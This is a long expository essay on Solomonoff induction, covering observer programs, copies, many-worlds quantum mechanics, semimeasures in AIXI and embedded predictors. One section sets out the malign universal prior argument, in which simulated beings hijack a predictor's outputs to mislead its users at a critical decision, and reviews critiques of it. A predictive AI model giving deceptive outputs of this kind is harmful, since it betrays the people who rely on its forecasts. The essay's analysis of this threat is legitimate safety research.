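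A commenter replies that the second set of probabilities is wrong. The hypotheses describe a whole history of experiences, and their lengths don't change when somebody is shot. Not having been shot is only evidence, which eliminates one of the three possibilities and leaves a probability of 2/3 that you weren't copied and 1/3 that you are the survivor. The third bet then has an expected loss of about 0.63 bars, so you refuse it. Another commenter says that the first set of probabilities depends on how the program finds you. If it searches for a kind of thing, such as anything that isn't a paperclip in a universe full of paperclips, a second copy makes each one harder to pick out. If it uses coordinates, copying you adds a second location it could specify, but specifying the first takes no more bits than before.

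| How the program finds you | Before the shooting: uncopied, each copy | After it: uncopied, survivor | Bet refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a search | 1/2, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/3 | third |
| By coordinates | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 | first |

The post's defender answers that a program might identify you by a certain history, which only the survivor has once the two lives diverge. The reply is that the dead copy still exists in the past, so a program that picks out whoever is alive after a certain time needs extra bits to specify that time. The replies seem right to me about the three bets, because no program becomes shorter when someone dies. They also show that the method gives no single answer about copies until we know which pointers are shortest.

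In another case from the discussion, the being makes 10¹⁰⁰ copies of the only person in an otherwise empty universe and tells each copy a different 100-digit number. Picking out one copy now takes about 332 more bits. The copying adds these bits, and telling the copies their numbers adds no more. Before the copies hear their numbers, they all have the same data, so the weights of all the pointers add together. Once a copy hears its number, only one pointer fits its data, and the 332 bits appear as log loss.

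### Worlds whose inhabitants choose the output

Short pointers raise another problem, which Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, described in a 2016 blog post and Xu sets out in detail. Some short programs compute simple universes in which intelligent beings could evolve. These beings might work out which places in their universe a short observer program would read, such as one cell of a Game of Life grid at regular intervals, and take control of them. They could then print correct predictions of someone else's data, which would keep their program in the mixture, until that person relied on the predictor for an important decision, when they could print whatever suited them. Xu guesses that the Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a rule for reading a cell would together take about 16 bytes, with 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The data before such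 a decision would contain at least a million bytes of information. According to a review below the post, the beings' advantage lies in the observer program. An ordinary hypothesis needs extra bits for rules that connect its world to the predictor's data, while the beings can work out for themselves whose data to imitate.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns harmful need not be longer than one that keeps predicting well, because the beings make that choice and the program doesn't have to contain it. The beings may be unable to control the cells that are easiest to read, since a reading that starts at generation 0 begins long before there is any life, but Xu answers that ordinary hypotheses can't use the easiest pointers either. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) objects that the beings would have to understand the universal distribution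 well enough to steer it without having the computing power to use it. A commenter replies that algorithms for the same problem often differ that much in efficiency. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, now gives the argument some credence but still has many reservations. A comment on Wyeth's post points out that even a version of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time has a bound on its total prediction errors. This bound limits the errors the beings can cause, but it doesn't prevent an error on the one prediction that matters. The 16 bytes seem to me the weakest part of the argument, because half of them are for a starting pattern that fits into an eight-by-eight square, and Xu offers no evidence that any pattern of that size leads to intelligent life.

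## Many-worlds quantum mechanics as a disputed case

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement occurs, and a different version of the observer sees each one. The address that specifies one version of the observer therefore gets longer with every measurement. Some supporters say that Solomonoff's method favours this interpretation because its laws are short, while some critics say that the method rejects it outright. They disagree mainly about what a many-worlds program has to print.

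### Wave functions, collapse and branches

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wave function, which assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each possible arrangement of the system. The Schrödinger equation determines how the amplitudes change over time. Under the Born rule, the probability of a result is the squared magnitude of its amplitude. In the textbook account, a measurement collapses the wave function, leaving only the part that matches the result. Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that this collapse never happens. In his account, the instrument and the physicist also obey the Schrödinger equation, and the wave function develops a branch for each result, with a version of the physicist in each. Interactions with the surroundings keep the branches from noticeably affecting one another, a process called decoherence.

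Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, imagines a physicist, Angélica, who measures the spins of n silver atoms. She prepares each atom with its spin along one axis, measures it along a perpendicular axis, and writes down 1 for up and 0 for down. Both results have amplitude 1/√2, so each has a probability of one half. Without collapse, the final wave function contains 2^n branches, and in each one an Angélica has written down a different string of n bits. If n is large, nearly every Angélica has written down about as many ones as zeros, as she would if she had tossed a fair coin n times.

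### Counting laws instead of worlds

People often object that so many worlds violate Occam's razor. Yudkowsky replies in *Decoherence is Simple* that the razor, as Solomonoff's method applies it, counts the bits of a program, not the objects it simulates or the memory it uses. A gram of hydrogen contains about six hundred billion trillion atoms, which doesn't count against chemistry, but a theory with that many separate laws would need an enormous amount of evidence. In the many-worlds view, measurements follow the same rules as every other physical process, so the program doesn't need a law of collapse. It also doesn't need to list the branches, because a few compact laws generate them all.

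Yudkowsky's answer to the objection is correct, and Solomonoff induction does not penalize a program even for computing 2^1000 branches. But he also gives an example that complicates the case for many-worlds. He points out that "I will win the lottery" is a more complex hypothesis than "someone will win the lottery", even though it mentions only one person, because a program for it needs extra code to single out that person. A program that has to print one Angélica's results must likewise single out her branch.

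According to Tegmark, the wave function stays as simple after n spin measurements as it was before, but describing any one outcome takes n more bits. If the wave function really collapses, he adds, its own description grows by one bit with each measurement. After 1,000 measurements, the world program of a collapse theory would then be 1,000 bits longer than the many-worlds program.

Jürgen Schmidhuber argues along the same lines in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*. A program that computes every possible history of a universe with random noise is usually shorter than one that computes a single history, because the second program has to contain that history's noise. The shorter program therefore produces many worlds as a by-product. Tegmark argues in *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) that denying the other worlds requires complicating the theory with postulates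 that no experiment supports, such as collapse.

These comparisons concern only the world program q. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply to Tegmark's 1996 paper, asks whether physics deals with the information in the whole wave function or the information someone perceives in a single branch. Solomonoff's predictor deals with the second kind, because it receives one Angélica's string of results and a hypothesis has to account for that string.

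In *Why Many-Worlds is not like Copernicanism*, Aaronson disputes another popular argument, which he attributes to proponents such as the physicist David Deutsch. They argue that many-worlds, like Copernican astronomy, is a larger picture of the universe that follows from Occam's razor and the observed facts. But in Hutter's accounting, both the Sun-centred model and many-worlds have to make up for a longer observer program.

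### A program that prints every branch

Critics on LessWrong argue that a program that computes the wave function and prints the results from every branch is ruled out, because a program stays in the mixture only if its output begins with the observed data. Suppose that Angélica measures three atoms and gets 101. A program that prints all the possible records in order starts with 000, so its first bit is wrong and it drops out. One critic concludes that Solomonoff induction would never find many-worlds, though he adds that this doesn't show that the other worlds don't exist.

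The critics are right about programs that print every branch. A supporter cannot reply that 101 appears later in the output, because by that standard the string of all the counting numbers would explain everything.

But a many-worlds hypothesis, like the blinker program, doesn't have to print everything it computes. It can compute the whole wave function on its work tape while an observer program s reads one record from it. The critics' argument rules out only the simulation without an observer program, which is an incomplete hypothesis.

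Some critics accept this but object that supporters don't count the reading step in the program's length. This is a better objection, but it also applies to collapse theories. The Schrödinger equation alone doesn't choose a result, so a collapse program needs a rule that does. One critic suggests that decoherence could make this choice without extra computation, because it disperses the unlikely possibilities into the surroundings. Decoherence explains why the branches stop interfering with one another, but it leaves all of them in the wave function, so a single-world program still needs something to pick one.

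Another critic doubts that a deterministic machine can represent collapse fairly. A pseudo-random generator, which computes irregular-looking bits from a short seed, would give the wrong results. With a 100-bit seed, for example, it can produce at most 2^100 of the 2^1000 possible records. The critic also thinks a collapse theorist should be able to write "pick at random" as a single instruction. The coin flips on the input tape answer both objections, since a program can read a new flip whenever it needs a random result.

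### The bill for a thousand spins

Suppose Angélica measures 1,000 atoms. The collapse program reads one flip for each atom, keeps the part of the wave function that matches it, and deletes the other part. The many-worlds program keeps both parts and uses the flip to select which branch to follow. Both programs assign the probability 2^−1000 to her record, so each needs 1,000 bits to specify the results.

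The lengths in this table are invented, apart from the last row before the total.

| Part of the program | Collapse | Many-worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state and wave equation | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Finding Angélica and reading her notes | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Rule that picks results and deletes the rest | 300 | none |
| Rule that follows one branch | none | 250 |
| The 1,000 results | 1,000 | 1,000 |
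| Total | 21,300 | 21,250 |

The many-worlds program is 50 bits shorter, so it has 2^50 (about a quadrillion) times the weight of the collapse program. If the rule for following a branch took 350 bits instead of 250, the collapse program would have the advantage by the same factor. Another 1,000 measurements would add 1,000 bits to each total and leave the difference at 50. The comparison therefore depends on whether the rule for collapse is longer than the rule for following a branch.

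The growing advantage that Tegmark found in the world program has disappeared. The 1,000 bits are noise in the history of the world in the collapse theory, and part of the observer's location in many-worlds. Hutter says that his localisation of the observer has nothing to do with quantum measurement, although he allows that the two may have a deeper connection. In this example they are directly connected through those 1,000 bits. Hutter also notes that we can leave out bits that no theory under comparison predicts, since they add the same amount to every total.

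A third theory, pilot-wave theory, gives particles definite positions, and the wave function guides their motion. In this theory, the 1,000 bits specify the particles' starting positions, and a guidance rule replaces collapse.

The results needn't be equally likely. Suppose that each atom has a 3/4 probability of giving "up", and that 750 of the 1,000 do. Under the Born rule, each "up" takes log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, to encode, and each "down" takes two bits. The total is about 811 bits for either theory. A many-worlds program that ignored the amplitudes and gave both branches equal weight would need 1,000 bits, about 189 more, so the data count heavily against a many-worlds theory without the Born rule. Even if the rule were derived from deeper principles, the program would still have to compute the squares of the amplitudes.

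The 1,000 results alone can't justify any of this physics. The eight-bit coin program from the earlier example assigns them the same probability, and it is about 20,000 bits shorter than either total in the table. Comparing the two theories makes sense only for data that also include chemistry, starlight and everything else that quantum mechanics helps to predict. Müller expects Solomonoff induction to arrive at the probabilistic laws of quantum theory automatically from such data. It could do so without settling whether the other branches exist.

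### From a quantum state to a stream of observations

The table lists 250 bits for the branch-reading rule, but nobody has written the program. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued on LessWrong that even its outline is unclear. If we knew the exact quantum state of the universe, a program could pick an arrangement of all the particles according to the Born probabilities and record what an eye at some coordinates would see. That makes one observation easy to get, but the difficulty is getting the next one.

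The program could pick a fresh arrangement each time, but then the observer would seem to jump from branch to branch. Suppose Angélica measures each atom twice in quick succession. If the first result is up, the second is up too. A program that picks afresh gives the second result a probability of one half, so it needs 2,000 bits for 1,000 pairs of results when 1,000 bits would be enough. It may also print an up from one branch and then a down from another branch in which Angélica remembers the first result as down.

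Alternatively, the program could keep the arrangement it picked and use the Schrödinger equation to evolve it. But this arrangement gives every particle an exact position, which by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle leaves its momentum completely undetermined, so the particles would fly off in all directions. Soares concludes that a hypothesis needs more than the state, the Born rule and the observer's address. He guesses that the program should pick arrangements by the Born rule and favour those from which it can easily read the observer's remembered history.

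For Angélica, we can write such a rule down. Let W(x) be the total squared magnitude of all the branches in which her notes begin with the string x. The probability that the next bit is b is then

W(xb) / W(x).

If Angélica measures one atom twice and the first result is up, W(1) and W(11) are both 1/2, so the probability of a second up, W(11)/W(1), is 1, as it should be. If the second measurement is on a new atom, W(11) is 1/4 and the probability is 1/2. The rule never deletes a branch. The difficult part is computing W, because the program has to identify her notes among all possible arrangements of particles.

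One commenter who answered Soares proposed choosing the parts of the world that make up the "eyeball" and repeatedly projecting the wave function onto the states that the eyeball can distinguish. This works if the resulting branches hardly interfere afterwards, a condition physicists study under the name "consistent histories". The commenter thought it harder to say what makes a good eyeball and which of its states to use. Another commenter replied that nearly every specialist would give the same answer, so the question is hardly open. The eyeball is difficult to define with full rigor, but so is the link between physics and experience in a classical universe.

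A third commenter said that physicists already know how to predict a series of observations. They discard the results that didn't occur and rescale the rest, which looks like collapse. Soares replied that discarding every exact arrangement that conflicts with the observation would still disturb the momenta. The commenter answered that real measurements are never infinitely precise and that many, such as those of spin, don't concern position.

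Soares later said that he didn't consider the problem fundamentally hard, but that it has no consensus answer and many people who aren't physicists talk as if the Born rule already supplied one. Any code needed to solve the problem counts towards the length of the many-worlds program, which weakens the claim that many-worlds has shorter laws. However, a collapse program may need much of the same code. If it deletes branches whenever someone makes a measurement, it has to recognise a measurement and its possible results, so its rule could share most of its code with the rule for reading a branch. Deleting the other branches takes an extra instruction, but afterwards the program no longer has to check the old record. Nobody knows whether leaving out the instruction or the check saves more bits.

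### Randall's derivation of the Born rule

Few academic papers apply algorithmic probability directly to many-worlds. *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles* (Randall, 2016) uses it to explain why an observer should expect the Born probabilities if every result occurs. Randall's opponents say that an observer with two possible futures should assign each a probability of one half, whatever the amplitudes.

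Randall imagines a machine that copies you into three rooms, each with a closed box. Two boxes contain a live cat and one contains a dead cat, so your chance of finding a live cat is 2/3. He argues that it stays 2/3 even if the two rooms with live cats are so alike that the copies in them count as one observer, and that we should therefore count copies instead of distinguishable observers. For a world that consists only of a wave function, he proposes counting the programs that generate each possible future. If a future takes ΔH more bits to describe than the observer's present state, its probability is proportional to 2^−ΔH.

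The rest of the derivation has three steps.

1. Apart from the rescaling that makes the probabilities add up to one, the weight of a future depends only on its own branch.
2. The weight therefore doesn't depend on how we divide up the rest of the wave function.
3. By a theorem of Andrew Gleason and Paul Busch, the squared magnitude is the only rule for assigning probabilities that has this independence.

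To connect program lengths with amplitudes, Randall assumes that a wave function written as a list of frequencies is the shortest description of the observer's state. He argues that practical compression of sound and images works in much the same way, and he challenges doubters to suggest a better scheme. He acknowledges that he can't prove that algorithmic probability is the right measure, because nobody has fully formalised observers and their connection to the rest of the wave function, a gap close to the one Soares describes.

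The rescaling in the first step also seems to be a problem. The theorem requires weights that add up to one, without rescaling, for every way of dividing the wave function. Weights based on program length have to be rescaled differently for each division, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as they stand.

For the thousand spins, a record of all ups might take only 50 extra bits to describe, while a typical irregular record takes about 1,000. Randall's formula would make the regular record vastly more probable, but the Born rule gives both the probability 2^−1000. A LessWrong commenter raised the same objection to weighing observers by complexity, pointing out that ten heads in a row has a short description, yet we don't see such runs more often than chance predicts. Another commenter replied that the argument would count equally against Solomonoff induction. But Solomonoff's predictor can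 start by giving regular strings more probability and then learn from the data that the spins are irregular, whereas Randall's formula requires program lengths to reproduce the actual chances.

In *Objective and Subjective Solomonoff Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics*, Randall (2018) extends the approach to interpretations that treat probability as a degree of belief. He acknowledges that the independence in the second step can be justified in many ways that don't use algorithmic probability. So even a successful derivation of this kind wouldn't show that the Born rule depends on Solomonoff's theory.

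### How far program length can settle the matter

Even if someone wrote the shortest program for each theory, changing the universal machine could reverse a 50-bit difference between them, just as it could reverse the order of the sensors in the row of blinkers. One machine might have a built-in instruction for deleting part of a wave function, and another might have one for following a branch. More data wouldn't favor either program, because both predict the same observations.

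Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, argues that Solomonoff induction applies fully to quantum mechanics and proposes an objective way to choose the machine. He measures a message's complexity by a physical quantity, such as volume. This would determine the program lengths, but it is an awkward way to settle a dispute about physics, because people who disagree about whether wave functions collapse may also disagree about which physical quantity should define simplicity.

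When the theories make different predictions, the method can also compare them by how well they predict observations. In some collapse theories, particles localise at random at a fixed rate, whether or not anyone measures them. This would slightly disturb matter, and experiments can look for the disturbance. If such a theory predicted the results better by a thousandth of a bit per observation, it would make up a disadvantage of 50 bits after 50,000 observations. If it predicted them worse by the same amount, it would fall behind at the same rate, however short its rule for collapse.

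## When the data end, and when the predictor is part of the world

In the examples so far, the observer program reads forever, and the predictor is outside the world that a hypothesis describes. But cameras break, and any predictor is itself a physical object. In both cases, it is harder to separate the world from the data.

### A camera that stops

In the blinker world with its sensor on cell (3,2), we can add an instruction to the observer program s that makes the sensor fail after four readings. The world program q keeps computing new generations of the grid on the work tape, but the output tape stays at 1010. This hypothesis predicts that the data end after four bits, even though the world it describes runs forever.

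The program adds its weight to M(1010) but not to M(10100) or M(10101), so M(1010) exceeds their sum. This gap makes M a semimeasure rather than a measure. A program whose whole grid vanishes after four generations adds to the same gap, and so does one that prints 1010 and then loops forever without computing any world. Nobody can tell from the size of the gap alone whether a world ended, a camera failed or a program got stuck.

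If the sensor fails by chance, the gap changes as data come in. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, with equal prior weights. Both contain the blinker world and the same sensor. In the first, the sensor never fails. In the second, a coin flip before each reading decides whether it fails permanently.

| Data so far | Weight of sound sensor | Weight of fragile sensor | Probability that the alternation continues | Missing probability |
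|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| 101 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 17/18 | 1/18 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1/32 | 33/34 | 1/34 |

In the last row, the two weights add up to 34/64. The sound sensor passes its full 32/64 on to the next 1, and the fragile one passes on half of its 2/64. The remaining 1/64, which is 1/34 of the total, goes to neither a 1 nor a 0.

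In the full theory, the gap never closes completely because, for any string x, coin flips have some chance of producing a program that makes the universal machine print x and then stop, whatever the rest of the tape holds (Campbell, 2013, *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*).

### Taking the gap as an ending

Campbell thinks the gap is useful. He imagines a black box that falls to Earth and stamps zeros and ones on a tape. Unless somebody has looked inside and knows that the box will run forever, a forecast should cover three possibilities: a 0, a 1 or no further output. M gives a probability for each. Solomonoff wanted only the first two, so he normalised M, rescaling it at every step to make the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one. Campbell objects that the theorem used to show that the rescaled forecasts become accurate applies only to sources that never stop.

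In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) apply the same reading to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which uses a version of Solomonoff's mixture to choose actions that bring it the most reward. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. They define death as receiving no further percepts, so the missing probability becomes the agent's estimate of its chance of dying.

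They then compare this with a more familiar way to model death. They add a death percept to the world, give it the missing probability, and let it repeat forever with a reward of zero. The new model's probabilities sum to one, and they prove that every policy has the same value in it as in the old one. An agent that treats the gap as death therefore assumes that death is worth zero, although nobody chose that number. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.3 a day. It will avoid an action that ends the data. If we subtract 1 from every reward, it expects −0.7 a day and will take that action, since an ending is still worth zero. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent should do.

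Suppose the real sensor is the fragile one of the two above. Only one such sensor in 16 delivers all four readings, but when one does, its predictor puts 16/17 of the weight on the sound sensor. Only a failure would be evidence for the fragile sensor, and after a failure the predictor gets no more data to learn from. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for AIXI. If the real environment is computable and sometimes ends the data, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step still falls to zero along any history that continues.

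The estimate covers only the actions the agent takes. In their example, one action is always safe and another amounts to jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gets the same data whether or not the jump would kill it, so it can keep believing that jumping would be fatal. They describe this as the difference between learning that it will live forever and learning that it is immortal.

### Taking the gap as ignorance

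Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They propose that a program which prints nothing more has merely failed to make a forecast. The mixture then does not determine how to divide that program's weight between 0 and 1 as the next bit, and any division is admissible. Statisticians call the resulting collection of probability distributions a credal set.

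Their simplest example gives every string of n bits the probability 2^−(n+1), except the empty string, which has probability 1. The two one-bit strings have a total probability of only 1/2, so half the probability is missing before the first bit. That half could be the probability that the data end before any bit appears, with fair coin flips otherwise. It could also represent ignorance, with half the belief committed to a fair coin and the other half not committed to any distribution.

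Campbell's example shows how the readings differ after some data have come in. He gives the string 010 a probability of 0.6, of which 0.3 goes to 0100, 0.1 to 0101, and 0.2 to neither.

| Reading of the gap | Next bit is 0 | Next bit is 1 | Nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ending | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Ignorance | 1/2 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/2 | not considered |
| Normalisation | 3/4 | 1/4 | not considered |

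Whether the gap is treated as an ending or as ignorance can change which action is better. In a second example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent chooses at every step between a safe action with reward 1 and a risky one with reward 2, after which the data end with probability one half before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t. Always playing safe is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the gap is an ending, always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the safe action is better. If the gap is ignorance, a cautious agent can assume the worst continuation that the rewards allow, a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the risky action is better.

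The two authors point out that ignorance does not require that caution, and they call their analysis exploratory. The two readings agree in some other cases, such as when the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation is then worth the same as an ending.

An informal companion piece, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, argues against reading the end of the data as the agent's death. The data are comparatively likely to end after strings with short descriptions. A few of these may coincide with the destruction of the agent's machine, but many have nothing to do with it. Conversely, an agent might expect its machine to be destroyed and still expect data afterwards, such as a black picture or a view of events that its actions no longer affect. In favour of normalisation, the piece reports that the rescaled M can learn the predictable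 bits in a sequence whose other bits are chosen to disrupt its predictions, while the original M can fail to.

Sterkenburg has a more basic objection to the reading of the gap as an ending. Bit sequences are supposed to be a fully general format because bits can encode anything, so why not encode the ending too? For the failing sensor this is easy. We can write each reading as two bits, 11 for a live cell and 10 for a dead one, and use 00 for "no reading". A sensor that fails after four readings then yields

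11 10 11 10 00 00 00 …

and a hypothesis that predicts the failure assigns ordinary probabilities to ordinary symbols.

The death percept in the 2016 proof serves the same purpose. But when M is applied to the new code, its probabilities for what comes next still sum to less than one, because some programs print 11 10 11 10 and then nothing, not even 00. If 00 already means that the sensor has failed, this remaining gap must mean something else. The objection seems decisive for cameras, since a predictor can survive the loss of its camera and receive the code. It is weaker for the predictor's own death, after which nobody is left to receive the code, although even then most of the gap comes from programs unrelated to death.

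### Does an ending always cost extra bits?

*Solomonoff's solipsism*, the forum post that claimed every hypothesis is a one-dimensional world, also claims in passing that an ending always makes a sequence more complex. It concludes that "some kind of solipsistic afterlife" is quite probable.

This is correct for the alternating program, which loops forever by default. A version that stops after n bits has to contain n or a way to compute it. But a program that only prints a stored list stops when the list ends, and needs an extra instruction to continue. Also, most infinite sequences have no program, while every finite string has a program that prints it and stops.

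If a hypothesis models a world, the end of the data may follow from laws that the data already support. Suppose a camera's picture includes its own battery gauge, which has fallen by one point per frame from 100 to 3. A hypothesis that simulates the battery and has it power the camera predicts that the frames will stop, without a separate instruction to stop them. To predict endless frames, it would need an additional rule that keeps the camera running on an empty battery.

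The kind of risk determines how much survival helps the endless hypothesis. Suppose an exemption from failure takes 50 bits to specify. If the camera has one chance in a thousand of failing at each frame, every frame that arrives slightly favours the exemption, and the two hypotheses have equal weight after about 34,600 frames. Survival gives no such evidence when the risk is the battery running out, because both hypotheses predict that the frames will continue until the gauge reads zero. Until then, the hypothesis with the exemption stays 2^50 times lighter.

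Calling an endless sequence an "afterlife" also assumes too much, because the sequence may consist of the zeros that a dead camera's cable delivers. A high probability for endless zeros doesn't imply that endless experience is probable.

### Cai, a tile that looks at its neighbours

The second difficulty arises even when the data never stop. Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* introduces it with an imaginary predictor called Cai, which receives a sequence of colours: cyan (C), magenta (M) and yellow (Y). So far it has received

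CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY

and has to predict the next four. Cai supposes that it is a black tile in the middle of a three-by-three grid, where every tile is white, black or grey and changes according to fixed laws. It takes each group of four colours to show the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

In the third group the northern patch is cyan, though it was yellow before and is yellow again afterward. Two hypotheses account for this.

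- Hypothesis A says that black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. The northern tile really did turn black for a moment. The laws of the grid therefore need several clauses about when white tiles turn black and black ones turn white.
- Hypothesis B says that grey and white neighbours swap shades and nothing else ever changes. The northern tile was grey, and Cai sees grey as cyan when it looks north.

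Bensinger calls the part of a hypothesis that links tiles to colours a bridge hypothesis. A has the simpler bridge and B has the simpler physics. The bridge is part of program s and the physical laws are part of program q, so A saves bits in s and B saves bits in q. A and B also predict different colours next, so data can help to decide between them.

A theory can go too far in simplifying either the world or the bridge. If the bridge can be arbitrarily complex, the whole universe could be an apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complicated experience. If the bridge has to be trivial, the world must consist of objects shaped exactly like the observer's sensations. Adding up the lengths of q and s rules out neither extreme, but it penalizes the apricot theory for its long bridge.

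So far an observer program can do everything that Cai needs. Bensinger objects that the leading models of induction, including Solomonoff's, don't let a reasoner treat its own computations as processes in the world. Cai represents itself as one black tile, but no single tile could weigh hypotheses about a grid. Either Cai's thinking happens somewhere outside the grid, or the grid is far more complicated than Cai supposes. Cai can't fix this by adding a complete picture of itself, because that picture would have to include a picture of itself, and so on without end.

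In Solomonoff's set-up, the world affects the predictor only by supplying the next bit. The method assumes that the predictor's record of past bits and its calculation are sound. Suppose the predictor is a computer on a desk, and a magnet beside it changes its stored record from 1010 to 1011. The computer will then make its next forecast from the wrong string and discard the program that alternates 1s and 0s. A hypothesis can describe the computer and the magnet, and might even have predicted the change, but the rule for making forecasts has no step that uses this knowledge to correct the record.

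### Why the predictor is missing from its own hypotheses

Bensinger's complaint is about how the theory is set up, but there is also a mathematical obstacle. Suppose someone had a machine that computed M's forecasts, and wired a lamp to it. The machine's data are the states of the lamp, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The lamp comes on whenever the machine's probability for a 1 is at most one half, and stays off otherwise.

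M then assigns a probability of at most one half to every bit that arrives. The sequence can't be computable, because M learns every computable sequence. M incurs at least one bit of log loss on every reading. A fair coin incurs exactly one, and M's total loss can exceed the coin's by at most a constant. M therefore predicts the lamp about as well as a coin would, although its own forecasts determine every state of the lamp.

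This is Putnam's argument with the predictor placed inside the world. A computable hypothesis that contained the whole arrangement would have to compute M's forecasts to output the lamp's states, and no program can compute them.

The semimeasure form changes less than one might hope. Levin's wider class contains M, so M is one of its own hypotheses. But a computer can approach only the values M(x) steadily from below, not the forecasts. As a hypothesis, M just runs random programs and doesn't describe a world with a working forecaster in it. Every hypothesis in the class also gives the lamp's record a probability that shrinks to zero. A reply to *Solomonoff's solipsism* says that a Solomonoff inductor can't model itself or another inductor, which is true of the forecaster but not of the distribution M.

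Any predictor that someone could build would be computable, so M can have hypotheses about it. But such a predictor has a similar problem with hypotheses about itself. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, considers a predictor that tries only programs below a certain length and runs each for at most t steps per turn. Running them all takes more than t steps. A program that simulates the predictor's world must also simulate the predictor, so it too takes more than t steps, and the predictor never tries it. Soares concludes that the predictor "would assign zero probability to its own existence!" This is right for hypotheses that simulate everything, but a program that leaves the predictor out may still fit within the limit and forecast well, as the alternating program does without a grid.

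### Three attempts at repair

Soares's paper states the problem without claiming to solve it. The precise score for Solomonoff's task is the predictor's log loss on every possible environment, weighted by each environment's simplicity. Soares asks for a similar score for a predictor inside its environment and finds three things undecided.

1. The list of environments should include only those that contain the predictor. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain an algorithm.
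2. The score has to cover cases where the predictor builds itself a new sensor, makes its surroundings easier to predict, or has its insides altered.
3. The environments need weights that favour simple ones, but it is not obvious how to measure simplicity if possible worlds aren't simply programs.

He illustrates the difficulty with a box that holds ten prizes. A player may take one, or crack the box and get all ten by reversing a very demanding calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the player's computer runs too hot. What the player gets therefore depends on how much it has computed, which is left out of a model where the environment receives only the player's final choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of such problems, adds that an agent of this kind must use models that fit inside the world they describe, and must also think of itself as made of parts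 that something else could modify.

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) uses hypotheses about the state of the physical world and the results of computations together, instead of hypotheses that assign probabilities to a stream of observations. Like credal sets, these hypotheses are imprecise. An operation called the bridge transform takes such a hypothesis and works out, roughly, which programs the physical world is running. The agent locates itself in the world by finding where its own program runs, so it needs no separate pointer to a camera. The imprecision is essential because if a reasoner is already certain that 2 + 2 is 4, nothing in the world could show whether the world has computed it.

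Kosoy and Appel prove the mathematical properties of their construction in two companion posts. Their definition directly addresses the first item on Soares's list. The theorems can't settle whether the definition picks out the programs that we would ordinarily say a world is running.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to Solomonoff induction. Its agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis describes a "universe" that includes the agent and any other agents around it. An agent's own actions are then evidence about the rest of the universe, for example about how a similar agent will act.

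The forecasts become accurate if the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition known as a grain of truth. The lamp example did not meet this condition. The paper meets it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the probable outputs of machines, including machines that consult the oracle. When a definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. If asked whether the lamp is more likely to be on than off, it returns yes half the time, so the lamp comes on with probability one half and neither answer is wrong.

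Meulemans and colleagues prove two main results. First, agents that satisfy the condition come to give nearly the best response to their own beliefs, including their beliefs about themselves. Second, with the oracle, a universal agent can satisfy the condition while its hypotheses include every computable universe. By Putnam's argument, an agent that learns every computable universe can't itself be computable, so no physical machine could match this ideal either. The agent's history is still a list of actions and percepts, so it records a magnet near the memory only through what the agent later does or perceives.

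## What the weights say about the unobserved world

After the data 1010, the mixture of four example hypotheses gives a probability of 0.89 that the next bit is 1. Someone might also ask how probable it is that there are at least three live cells. The blinker world has exactly three in every generation, although the sensor reads only one cell. Solomonoff's method gives the blinker world a posterior weight, but it doesn't supply everything needed to turn the weights into a probability that at least three cells are live.

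### From programs to worlds

The natural approach is to add up the weights of the programs whose worlds make the claim true:

P(claim | x) = Σ w(p | x) T(p).

The sum runs over all programs, and w(p | x) is the posterior weight of program p after the observation sequence x. T(p) is 1 if the claim is true in the world that p describes, and 0 if it is false.

A program's next bit appears on its output tape, so we can check whether it is 1 without interpreting what the program describes. To check the claim about cells, we need a map that takes a program and returns a world, and the definition of M doesn't include one.

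In the blinker program, part of the map is easy to work out because Conway's rules determine which symbol means live. The work tape holds 25 bits at a time, and they change according to those rules if 1 means live. If 0 meant live, the grid would have 22 live cells, and the second cell in the top row would have at least four live neighbours. That cell should then die of overcrowding, but it never changes.

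This works only for someone who already thinks to look for Conway's rules. A program that multiplies two numbers may be computing a force from a mass and an acceleration, or electrical power from a current and a voltage. Programmers choose variable names such as "mass" to remind themselves what the numbers represent, but replacing every name with a random string leaves the output unchanged.

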